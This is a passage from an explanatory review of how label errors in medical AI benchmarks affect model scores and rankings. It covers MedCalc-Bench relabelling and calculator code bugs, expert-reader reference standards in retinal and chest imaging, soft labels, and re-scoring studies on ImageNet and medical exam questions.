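Scoring rules change too. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the older rule, so either answer is defensible.

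### Four models under old and new labels

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues ran four frontier models on the 887 items, with web search and code execution. The models scored 65.7%, 69.4%, 62.5% and 67.8% against the old labels, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones.

That range of gains isn't enough to tell whether the order of the models changed. Under the old labels, the first model scored 6.9 points higher than the last. The largest gain was about 7 points more than the smallest, so the last model could have caught up with the first, or the order could have stayed the same.

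The old scores were a poor basis for ranking these models. A model that reproduced every new label would match the old labels on only the 601 undisputed items and score 67.8%. All four models scored within about five points of that figure, and one exceeded it with 69.4%. That model must have matched about 15 old labels that the new ones contradict, unless its answers fell between the two labels and within the margin of both. The 67.8% figure would be somewhat higher if the scoring allowed whole-number scores to be off by one, as the comparison with physicians did. A small lead near that figure may only mean that a model shares more of GPT-4's mistakes.

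The new labels could introduce their own bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced at least 837 of the 887, and newer models from the same family may label ambiguous notes the same way. Physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels they checked. If the same share of new labels is wrong across all 286 disputed items, about 74 items, or 8.4% of the set, are mislabeled. A model that made all of Gemini's mistakes would then score up to 8.4 points higher than an equally accurate model that made none of them. That difference is larger than the gap between the first- and last-place models under the old labels.

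The 50 items are a worst case, because the others are less disputed and probably easier. The team replaced Gemini's labels on these items with the physicians' answers and revised other labels where a physician's answer revealed a systematic mistake. Every model's score then rose by 16 points or more, which is strong evidence that the old labels understated what these models can do. But the new labels are not neutral enough to choose between Gemini and a competitor with a similar score. Scoring against only the physicians' own answers avoids this bias, but with 50 items, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Ye and colleagues add that physicians also make calculation errors, and with only one physician per item, there is no way to catch them.

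### Training on the wrong answers

MedCalc-Bench includes a large training set that developers use to improve their models. To test how label errors in this set affect a model, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on the same 4,593 questions. They used the old labels for one copy and Gemini's new labels for the other, and kept everything else the same, including the order of the questions.

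Each copy of the model was trained by reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts at each question, and each attempt scored 0.9 for matching the label and 0.1 for putting the answer in a readable format. The training program then raised the probability of the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

A plausible wrong label does more damage in training than an absurd one. Suppose two of eight readable attempts match a wrong label. The average reward is 0.325, so those two are 0.675 above it and the other six are 0.225 below it. Training then makes the mistake more likely and any correct attempt less likely. An absurd label, such as an anion gap of −2.75, might match none of the eight. They would then all earn the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

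Both copies of the model began at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on new labels averaged 51.9% and the copy trained on old labels 38.4%, a difference of 13.5 points. The published 95% intervals are less than two points either way, but they measure how much the scores varied between saved checkpoints from the same training run. The difference is about seven questions out of 50, so it could be quite different on another set of patients.

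The two copies scored 71.4% and 62.6% against the new labels on the 887 items, a difference of 8.7 points before rounding. This larger test is less convincing because Gemini supplied the winning copy's training labels and nearly all the test labels.

"Unknown" answers may explain much of the difference. The old labels never include "unknown", so the copy trained on them never received the larger reward for giving that answer when a note lacked information. The new labels use "unknown" for 66 of the 887 test items (7.4%). If only one copy learned to give that answer when appropriate, this alone could account for most of the 8.7-point difference. That would still be a real improvement, but a narrower one than better calculation in general.

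The two copies scored much closer together on labels from neither side of the experiment. Ye and colleagues tested them on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, using two settings for how randomly the models chose their words. The copy trained on new labels scored higher in all six comparisons, but by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. The team attributes this to a small model's inability to carry much of what it learns over to other tasks. That makes sense for MedQA's exam questions, but the later versions of MedCalc-Bench involve the same kind of calculation. Part of the 8.7 points probably reflects how Gemini tends to label cases, such as when it answers "unknown" and which day's values it uses. A model could also lose points on the later versions for answering "unknown" where their labels give a number.

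The experiment supports the claim that wrong labels made this model worse, since the same copy scored better against both the physicians' answers and Gemini's. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment covered only one small model.

### A misspelt word in the calculator code

Even when GPT-4 extracted the right values from a note, the script could calculate the wrong score from them. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compares the code for all 55 calculators with the original medical publications, guidelines and MDCalc's documentation, and reports more than 20 errors. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and used language models to help review the code.

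One error is in the code for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for a patient's long-term illnesses. The code looked for "liver_diease" where the data had "liver_disease", so every patient with liver disease got no points for it. Moderate or severe liver disease is normally worth 3 points, so a patient with a true score of 5 would have a label of 2.

Such an error can favor some models over others, even though no language model would make the same typing mistake. A model that overlooks the liver disease in a note also leaves out the points and matches the label, while a model that includes them is marked wrong. Missed diagnoses in hospital records have a similar effect. A model trained on the benchmark can score even higher, because the same scripts produced the training labels and it can learn to ignore liver disease.

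A similar mismatch between two names stopped the code from adding points for chronic illness to APACHE-II, a score of how sick an intensive care patient is. The code also used the wrong factor to convert the strength of fentanyl patches to morphine, 0.13 instead of the 2.4 given in the US guideline. For a patch that releases 50 micrograms an hour, the label would be 6.5 mg of morphine a day instead of 120 mg.

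Not every item on Krohn-Grimberghe's list is a label error. He counts replacing MELD-Na, a liver score, with its successor MELD 3.0 as a correction, but the older formula gives the right answer if a question asks for MELD-Na. He also doesn't report how many labels the errors changed, so his total can't be added to the 27.3%. The two audits must also overlap, since Ye and colleagues found faulty code as well, including a Glasgow Coma Scale script that counted one value twice.

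Code errors are easier to fix than errors from misread notes. Correcting one word in the code fixes the Charlson score of every patient with liver disease, but reviewers have to check individual notes to find each haemoglobin level recorded as albumin.

### Does the benchmark test medicine or memory?

Krohn-Grimberghe also argues that correct labels would not make MedCalc-Bench a good test of clinical reasoning. In the standard setup, a model has to remember the formula, find the right values in the note and do the arithmetic. He points out that doctors don't memorize APACHE-II because they use a calculator. Copying the wrong lab value from a chart is a more serious error for a doctor than forgetting a formula.

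To measure how much memory matters, he added each calculator's specification to the question, as in an open-book exam. He tested two inexpensive models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI on the benchmark's Verified version, which has 1,100 test items, but ran GLM-4.7 on a sample of only 275.

| Model | Standard question | With the specification | With the specification and step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
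| GLM-4.6V | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

The specification raised GLM-4.6V's score by about 30 points, while guidance on how to work through the problem added almost nothing. GLM-4.6V led GLM-4.7 by 16 points on the standard questions but trailed it by 4 with the specification. However, Krohn-Grimberghe ran the models through different software and suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes used Python for the arithmetic without being told to. A 4-point lead on 275 items is also within sampling error. The reversal is therefore more a warning about test conditions than evidence that GLM-4.7 is the better model.

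His conclusion that the benchmark mostly tests recall is persuasive, but part of the 30-point gain may have another cause. The specifications came from the benchmark's own code, so they included which version of a formula the labels used as well as how the formula worked. The models no longer had to guess between, for example, the 2009 and 2021 equations for kidney function, and such guesses have little to do with memory or medicine. The benchmark's developers intended to test knowledge of the formulas, so the high share of recall is a fault only if a reader takes the score as a measure of clinical skill.

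He then gave the 198 items that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a much stronger model from OpenAI, which solved 140 of them. He attributed 19 of the other 58 failures to faulty labels or scoring, 29 to mistakes by the model and 10 to ambiguity. The APACHE-II mismatch accounted for 10 of the 19. Assuming GPT-5.2 Thinking would also solve every item that GLM-4.6V got right, its score would be 94.7%, or 97.4% with credit for the faulty and ambiguous items.

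The shares of faulty items in the Verified test set (19 items, or 1.7%) and the original (27.3%) are not comparable, because Krohn-Grimberghe corrected some of the calculators before scoring and looked for bad labels only where both models had failed. If the benchmark's specification contains an error, a model that follows it can match the wrong label, and his check would miss that item.

### One name, several tests

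MedCalc-Bench's developers published versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and another, MedCalc-Bench-Verified, in December. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items and annotations, and they describe the changes in Verified as similarly extensive. The brief release notes don't explain in detail how the labelling changed. MedCalc-Bench scores from different versions can therefore be based on largely different questions, with labels made in different ways.

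In January 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 47.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without saying which version of the benchmark it used. Ye and colleagues ran both models on versions 1.0 and 1.2, with code execution. Their results for version 1.0 were closer to Anthropic's, so the company probably used the original labels. The table also includes the Qwen copy trained on Gemini's labels, though that model had no tools.

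| Version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B, trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, original labels | 50.7% | 62.6% | not reported |
| 1.0, Gemini's labels (887 items) | not reported | not reported | 71.4% |
| 1.2 | 65.3% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Verified | not reported | not reported | 63.0% |

Sonnet scored 18 points higher on version 1.2 than on 1.0, and Haiku 15 points higher, so Sonnet's lead grew from 11.9 to 15.2 points. If 27.3% of the labels were wrong, uniform noise on questions with many possible numerical answers would shrink a 15.2-point lead to about 11.1, close to the 11.9 on version 1.0. This is only a rough check because most of the questions also changed, but it is consistent with label errors hiding part of Sonnet's lead without reversing it.

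Comparing scores across benchmark versions can reverse a ranking. Krohn-Grimberghe collected published results in a table and warned that they are not directly comparable. The small Qwen model ranks second with 71.4%, ahead of Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 with 61.3%. However, Qwen was scored against Gemini's labels, while Opus was probably scored against the original ones. On version 1.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the same Qwen model by 17 points, but only Sonnet could run code.

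The same problem weakens Krohn-Grimberghe's claim that his open-book method surpassed all published results. His models scored 81.5% to 85.5% on Verified, but the previous record of 74% was set on the original version. Switching from version 1.0 to 1.2 alone raised Sonnet's score by more than that difference.

The version of MedCalc-Bench can also affect model choice indirectly, because the benchmark is one of the 37 test sets behind the MedHELM leaderboard. If new labels moved a model from last place to first on MedCalc-Bench alone, it would win eight more of its 296 head-to-head comparisons, raising its win rate by 2.7 percentage points. That increase is almost as large as the gap between the two leading models and the two versions of Claude Sonnet behind them.

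## Comparisons of expert readers in medical imaging

Relabeling the same medical images by a different procedure usually changes the models' scores and sometimes their ranking. The new labels may come from a discussion among readers instead of a vote, or from the image instead of the written report.

### Majority vote and adjudication in eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and clinics screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 of these photographs on a five-step scale. They first worked alone, then discussed every image they had disagreed on until all three agreed on a grade. The same three people produced both the majority vote of the independent grades and the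 final consensus, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the discussion.

On the 1,813 images that were clear enough to grade, the consensus grade differed from the majority vote on 113 (6.2%). It was more severe on 97 of them and less severe on 16. The consensus grade was moderate disease or worse on 210 images. The majority vote missed 25 of these (11.9%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 1,603. Individual specialists missed between 18% and 26% of the 210, and the majority vote of three ophthalmologists, who graded the same images separately, missed 16%.

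A majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three readers share. One retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common cause, found in 69 images, was a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel). Another 39 involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease.

Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of Google's grading software against both references. The table gives the AUROC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

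| Reference | Original model | Same model, sharper images | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The models rank in the same order under majority vote and consensus, but the gaps between them change. By majority vote, sharper images account for 2.6 of the 3.4 points gained, and the other changes, such as more training data and a newer network design, add 0.8. By consensus, sharper images add 1.8 points and the other changes add 2.6. A team that relied on the majority vote might have decided that the new design wasn't worth adopting. But the developers had tuned the full model on other images graded by consensus, which may have raised its score on the consensus labels.

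The majority vote and the models also seem to make errors on the same cases. If their errors were unrelated, the straight-line formula for AUROC and the error rates above would predict about 0.91 for the original model on the majority labels. It scored 0.952, and the other two models also exceeded the formula's predictions by 3 to 5 points. This is probably because the specialists tended to miss faint disease, to which the models also gave low scores.

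Sharper images helped more when the task was to detect even mild disease. They raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the model was scored against the consensus labels, but by only about 0.01 when it was scored against the majority vote. In the original model's small input images, a microaneurysm could be less than one pixel wide. Sharper images made these lesions detectable, but the majority vote had labeled 80 of the 335 diseased eyes as healthy, so correct detections were often counted as errors.

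### Chest X-rays labelled from reports and from images

The first checks of large chest X-ray collections examined the labels but did not compare models. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) describes one radiologist's review of about 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each disease label. Of the images labelled as emphysema, 14% showed it under a permissive rule and 10% under a clinical one. With 50 images, the true rate under the permissive rule could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. If it is 14%, a perfect emphysema detector would match only 14% of the positive labels, and its AUROC against the dataset's labels would be at most 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

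*Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) describes how Google researchers replaced some of the ChestX-ray14 labels with adjudicated ones. Three radiologists reviewed each of 4,374 images, including 1,962 test images, for four kinds of finding. They resolved disagreements in an anonymous online discussion, so that nobody would defer to a senior colleague. This often preserved difficult findings that only one radiologist had seen at first and that a majority vote would have discarded. Steiner and Shetty report that their models performed about as well as radiologists on the new labels, but they do not compare models under the old and new labels.

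Labels mined from reports are still widely used, and a recent check found them no more trustworthy. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists review 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR, collected at a Boston hospital, and CheXpert, collected at Stanford. The radiologists disputed about half of the public labels, and the original reports mostly supported the radiologists. The labelling software was therefore probably at fault more often than the doctors who wrote the reports. In one case, it labelled "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as pneumonia. The audit did not rank models either.

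The best evidence on how labels affect the ranking of models comes from Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two also labelled the 650 written reports without seeing the images. Fytas and colleagues then ranked more than 20 models by AUROC against each set of labels, and did the same with 735 images from MIMIC-CXR. The ranking differed between the two sets of labels, and for some findings the best model on one set did poorly on the other.

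This can happen even when both sets of labels are correct, because the report labels reflect the doctor's conclusions about the patient and not only what is visible in the image. A doctor who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough may write "pneumonia" about a shadow that a reader with only the image would call an opacity. A hospital that wants software to flag visible abnormalities should therefore give more weight to the image labels.

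Label differences unrelated to the models' outputs don't change the models' expected order by AUROC. A change of order therefore suggests that some models' outputs match one kind of label more closely than the other. Many of the models were trained on labels extracted from reports, which could favor them when the reference labels also come from reports. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, since 650 patients include few cases of the rarer findings.

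Newer test sets rely more on radiologists reading the images. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025), which describes a competition for X-ray models, used a test set that six annotators labelled by reading 406 reports. This avoids the labelling software's mistakes but not any omissions in the reports. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), which describes the next edition, lists 1,400 test cases with labels that radiologists reviewed and a smaller external set that radiologists labelled from the images.

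A panel that starts from existing labels can still repeat their errors. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted labels from reports, and 17 chest radiologists from four countries checked them, with three radiologists assigned to each study. They saw the image and the proposed labels but not the report, and were told to choose "Agree Mostly" if the labels were plausible. Like the doctors who rechecked MedQA, they may have been too ready to accept answers they were shown.

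Researchers must also decide how to treat labels marked "uncertain". *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026), which compares expert readings of 14,200 X-ray examinations with report-mined labels, counts an uncertain label as positive. Fytas and colleagues leave such labels out. A report containing the phrase "cannot exclude effusion" therefore counts as a case of effusion under the first rule and is left out of the test under the second.

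### Estimating errors without a second reader

No panel can feasibly reread millions of images. In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) used neural networks to estimate how many labels were wrong in datasets of prostate and kidney tissue. Each dataset consisted of small tiles cut from microscope slides and labelled as cancerous or benign. They trained a network on each dataset and measured how well it reproduced its own training labels. They distorted the images heavily during training so that the network couldn't easily memorize individual tiles. It should then learn what cancer generally looks like and fail to fit the labels that contradict this. They took the shortfall from a perfect fit as the error rate.

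The estimated label error rates for six datasets ranged from 0.03% to 17%. Both the lowest and highest rates came from prostate slides at the same Helsinki hospital. Two observers agreed on the annotations in the cleanest dataset, while in the noisiest, one of six pathologists annotated each case during routine work. To test the method, the team flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in the cleanest dataset. The method's estimates were 5.5%, 10.21% and 20.16%.

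This test is easier than the real problem, because randomly flipped labels have no pattern for a network to learn. If a pathologist always draws the edge of a tumour too wide, the network can learn to do the same, and the method will not detect the errors. Pohjonen and colleagues acknowledge that memorization also makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because the method counts a correctly labelled tile as noise if it is hard to recognize. The 17% is therefore a reason to recheck that dataset, but it is not a measured error rate. The study did not re-score its models on corrected labels, so it gives no evidence about how correction would affect their ranking.

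### Counting every reader's vote

A majority vote treats an image that five of eight readers call positive the same as one that all eight call positive. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) kept the individual votes and calculated a "soft" AUROC, in which an image with five of eight positive votes counts as five-eighths of a case and three-eighths of a non-case. Soft scores are usually lower, because no model can rank a disputed image correctly as both a case and a non-case.

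Lionetti and colleagues re-scored ten entries from the CheXpert leaderboard on five findings, using a soft score instead of majority vote. The leader changed on two findings, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis). On cardiomegaly, the first-place entry fell to sixth and the fourth-place entry rose to first. But their scores differed by only 0.004 under either method (0.947 to 0.943 by majority vote and 0.832 to 0.836 by the soft score). On a test set of about 500 images, a gap that small is probably within sampling error, so neither ranking is a good reason to prefer one entry over the other.

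The team also found larger reversals among simpler models. On collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in a Vietnamese X-ray collection, one model scored 3 points higher than another under majority vote but 2 points lower under the soft score. Such results are fragile when the finding is rare. In the CheXpert test for the same condition, one model had an AUROC of 0.145, far worse than guessing, probably because the test contains only a handful of cases.

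### One skin lesion and six dermatologists

With more than two possible diagnoses, the readers' opinions can become a full probability distribution. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied software that chooses among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Dermatologists had given each case a ranked list of possible diagnoses, sometimes with ties. For one lesion, six dermatologists answered as follows:

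| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma or bruising | – |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

A haemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels, while melanoma is a dangerous cancer. The usual method gives a condition 1 point each time a dermatologist ranks it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If tied conditions all get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33, so the single label is "haemangioma". It would have been "melanoma" if the first dermatologist had swapped their second and third choices.

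Dividing each condition's points by the total of 11.67 gives a distribution, with haemangioma at 30%, melanoma at 29% and six other conditions sharing the rest. Even this distribution is uncertain, because another six dermatologists would have produced different percentages. Stutz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to draw many plausible distributions and noted which condition ranked first in each.

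In one comparison, two models each named three conditions. Model A named haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while model B named haemangioma, ordinary mole and melanoma. Both get full marks if the label is "haemangioma". Under one way of drawing the distributions, model A's list included the top condition in 70% of draws, so it scored 0.7, while model B's list always included it, so it scored 1. A different statistical model gave scores of 0.52 for A and 0.99 for B.

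Scoring a model on the whole test set once for each draw gives a range of scores. Suppose a test has 400 clear-cut images, which model A gets right, and 100 like this lesion. With single labels, A scores 100%. If the draws for different images are independent, A averages 94%, and about 95% of its scores fall between 92% and 96%. On the real test set, accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the best and worst draws. The range for the gap between two models may be narrower, since a draw that lowers one model's score often lowers the other's too.

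Stutz and colleagues found that the ranking of their four models changed when they also required each model to match the set of the two or three most likely conditions. This requirement made the task harder as well as changing the reference, so the labels alone may not explain the new ranking. The width of the range also depends on how much the researchers choose to trust the dermatologists. With complete trust, the range shrinks to a single number.

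| Study | Readers | Change in the reference | Did the models change order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | 3 retina specialists | Majority vote to consensus | No, but the gaps between them changed |
| Oakden-Rayner | 1 radiologist | Report-mined label to image reading | No models compared |
| Steiner and Shetty | 3 radiologists per image | Report-mined label to consensus | Not compared under both |
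| Rafferty and Rajan | 2 radiologists | Report-mined label to expert review | No models re-scored |
| Fytas and colleagues | 2 consultants and a senior radiologist | Report label to image label | Yes |
| Lionetti and colleagues | 8 per CheXpert image | Majority vote to share of votes | Yes, but the CheXpert leaders were nearly tied |
| Stutz and colleagues | Several dermatologists per case | Single label to distribution | Yes, on the stricter task |

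### Does a clinical decision need a single answer?

The case for adjudication is that a clinic must decide whether to refer each patient, and careful discussion among specialists is about the best basis medicine has for that decision. Krause and colleagues found that discussion resolved many disagreements because the specialists learned to recognize dust spots and agreed on more precise boundaries between grades. A distribution of their original grades would have preserved the mistakes. If only one reader in three sees a real microaneurysm, the distribution gives a one-third chance of disease, while a discussion can establish that the lesion is there.

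Stutz and colleagues reply that discussion can't supply information that the image lacks. They reviewed the most disputed skin cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to inconclusive photographs or missing information and only a few cases to mistakes. The review was informal, but the point is sound. Closer inspection can settle a retinopathy grade because the grade describes what is visible in the photograph, but a skin diagnosis often depends on a biopsy, and even that may not be decisive. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in which pathologists' agreement had a kappa of only about 0.5.

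A clinic also has to decide what to do, and that decision depends on more than the most likely diagnosis. A doctor who thought there was a 29% chance of melanoma would refer the patient even if a haemangioma was slightly more likely. With "haemangioma" as the only label, model A gets full marks for a list that leaves out melanoma, so in this case the distribution is the better guide to which model is safer.

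Readers can combine the two approaches by first discussing an image to correct oversights and then recording any doubt that remains. But test results on the images that stay doubtful deserve little weight. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. For example, if two diagnoses are equally plausible and the test set records only one, an expert who picks either will match the recorded answer half the time, as would a coin toss between them.

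## Re-scoring of the same outputs against corrected labels

Researchers can test whether label errors change which model ranks first by re-scoring the same answers against corrected labels. The results vary widely. Removing doubtful medical exam questions left twelve models in almost the same order, while relabelling a set of everyday photographs put seventeen models in an order unrelated to the old one.

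### How re-scoring works

If the models' answers stay the same, any change in a score must come from the labels. Rewording the questions would add a second cause, and so would running the models again, because many models give different answers from one run to the next.

A common way to compare the two orders is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties:

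Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

If the top two of twelve models swap places, each moves by one rank, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/1,716, or 0.993. A hospital that wants only the best model would now pick a different one, even though the correlation is almost perfect. A re-scoring study therefore also needs to report which model came first before and after the labels were corrected.

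It matters, too, whether the researchers correct a mislabelled item or delete it. Suppose the right answer to a question is B but the key has C:

| First model's answer | Second model's answer | First model's lead under the wrong key | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | D | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting a test item with a wrong key removes the mark from a model that matched the key, but doesn't give one to a model that answered correctly. Deletion therefore tends to understate how much wrong keys distorted the comparison, though it suits items that are themselves defective.

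### The ImageNet experiment

In the best-known re-scoring study, published in 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated label errors in ten widely used non-medical test sets of images, text and audio. Software flagged suspect labels, and online workers confirmed that about half of those they checked were wrong. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for doodles.

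The team then compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 categories. They corrected 1,428 labels and removed another 1,488 images for which the workers had not agreed on one new label. After these changes, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before.

The models' ranking changed a great deal on the 1,428 corrected images alone. NASNet-large, a big network, ranked first against the original labels (19.6% agreement) but 29th against the corrected ones (66.3%). The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last (6.5%) to first (82.4%). Matching an original label on these images means repeating a labeller's mistake, and the researchers suspect that larger networks learn more of those mistakes.

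The correction changed the gap between these two networks by 29 points on the 1,428 images. Those are only 2.9% of the remaining test images, so the gap over the whole set changed by less than 0.9 points. A change of this size could not have reversed the ranking of two models more than 0.9 points apart.

To see how the models would compare on a noisier test set, Northcutt and colleagues then calculated the average result of discarding correctly labelled images at random. This raised the share of the 1,428 mislabelled images without adding new errors. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when that share reaches about 9%. On the original labels, the larger networks generally stay ahead however many images are discarded.

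ImageNet's ranking flips when the share of wrong labels rises by six percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9%, which is roughly a tripling rather than a 6% increase. Reaching that share requires discarding about 69% of the correctly labelled images. The calculation also assumes that the errors in a noisier test set would resemble the ones already found in ImageNet.

The 9% threshold is doubtful. ResNet-18 leads ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images, so the two would tie at 9% only if ResNet-50 led by about 0.9 points on the rest. Standard versions of these networks are about six points apart on ImageNet, which would put the tie at around 40%. The team also used a ResNet-50 to find the suspect labels and offered workers the software's preferred alternative. Both choices may have favoured some networks over others on these images.

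The matching result for CIFAR-10, a set of 10,000 small photographs, is much weaker. The network VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled images rises by five percentage points, but the team had corrected only 18 labels. VGG-11 was right on 12 of those images and VGG-19 on 7. The test set would have to shrink to about 350 images to raise the share that far.

The ranking on the full ImageNet set was stable, but correcting more of the labels might have changed the order of closely matched models. When experts reviewed a sample that included images the software had not flagged, they found enough further problems to suggest that about 20% of ImageNet's labels are faulty, so the "corrected" test set still contained most of its errors.

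### Medical exam questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared twelve language models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice questions for US licensing exams. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, audit 612 of the answer keys. It saw the question, the options and the key, but not the twelve models' answers. It first answered the question itself and then rated the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flag, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of 136 flags, 125 stood:

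| Questions | Audited | Wrong key | Outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models answered as keyed (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these are defective items rather than label errors, since only 25 of the 125 flags are for a wrong or outdated key.

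Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order only by breaking a tie between DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both had answered 2,671 questions correctly (86.83%). After the removal, Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%, which implies that Pro had agreed with the answer key on 28 of the flagged questions and Flash on 19. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is above 0.99.

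That stability is less impressive because 65 of the 125 removed questions could not have affected the order. All twelve models had been marked wrong on them, so removing them did not change any model's number of correct answers. Their removal accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the two DeepSeek scores.

Correcting those 65 keys could have changed the models' ranking. In one MedBullets question about a newborn with a swollen scalp, the key is C, but eight of the twelve models chose B. If B is the right answer, correcting the key would give a mark to those eight models and none to the other four, whereas deleting the question removes it from all twelve models' scores.

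The top two models are also close. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 2,717 questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 2,703. Qwen's lead comes entirely from PubMedQA, where it is 18 questions ahead, while Luna is 4 ahead on the other three sets combined. PubMedQA also has the largest share of questions that every model missed, 42 out of 500. Many of these depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One asks whether the Barthel index, a disability score, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". Expert rulings on PubMedQA's borderline questions could plausibly decide which model comes first.

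No clinician confirmed any of the flags. On 59 of the flagged questions, at least eight models had agreed on an answer other than the key, and the reviewer preferred that answer on 45 of them. The keys may be wrong, or the models and the reviewer may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the questions as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

The audit may also have missed errors. It found 25 wrong or outdated keys across four test sets, whereas the physicians in Google's study rejected about 37 in MedQA alone. Either Claude accepted some keys that the physicians would reject, or those keys are among the 2,464 questions it never checked. The unchecked questions include 1,076 on which the four leading models agreed but some of the other eight did not. The order of the lower-ranked models is therefore less certain, and only eight questions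 separate Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in sixth place from Mistral Large 3 in seventh.

### Reports that compare chest X-rays over time

When a patient has a second chest X-ray, the report should mention whether each finding has improved, worsened or stayed the same. *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) scored seven report-writing models on how well they did this. It used Qwen2.5-32B to extract the changes from both the radiologists' reports and the generated ones. On 500 reports with expert labels, Qwen2.5-32B extracted the changes with an F1 of 83.2%, so the reference labels it produced for the main test must contain errors.

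The team ran three tests of whether such errors would change the ranking of the seven models. First, they repeated the labelling five times with some randomness in Qwen's choice of words. Second, they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had done better on the 500 reports, instead of Qwen to label the radiologists' reports. Third, they compared the ranking with one based on human labels for 100 randomly chosen test cases. They report highly consistent rankings in the first two tests and a strong, statistically significant correlation in the third.

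The first test is the weakest because Qwen tends to choose "no change" in all five runs when the wording is ambiguous, which favours a report writer that often states that everything is unchanged. Gemini may have different biases, but only the human labels provide a check that doesn't depend on a language model.

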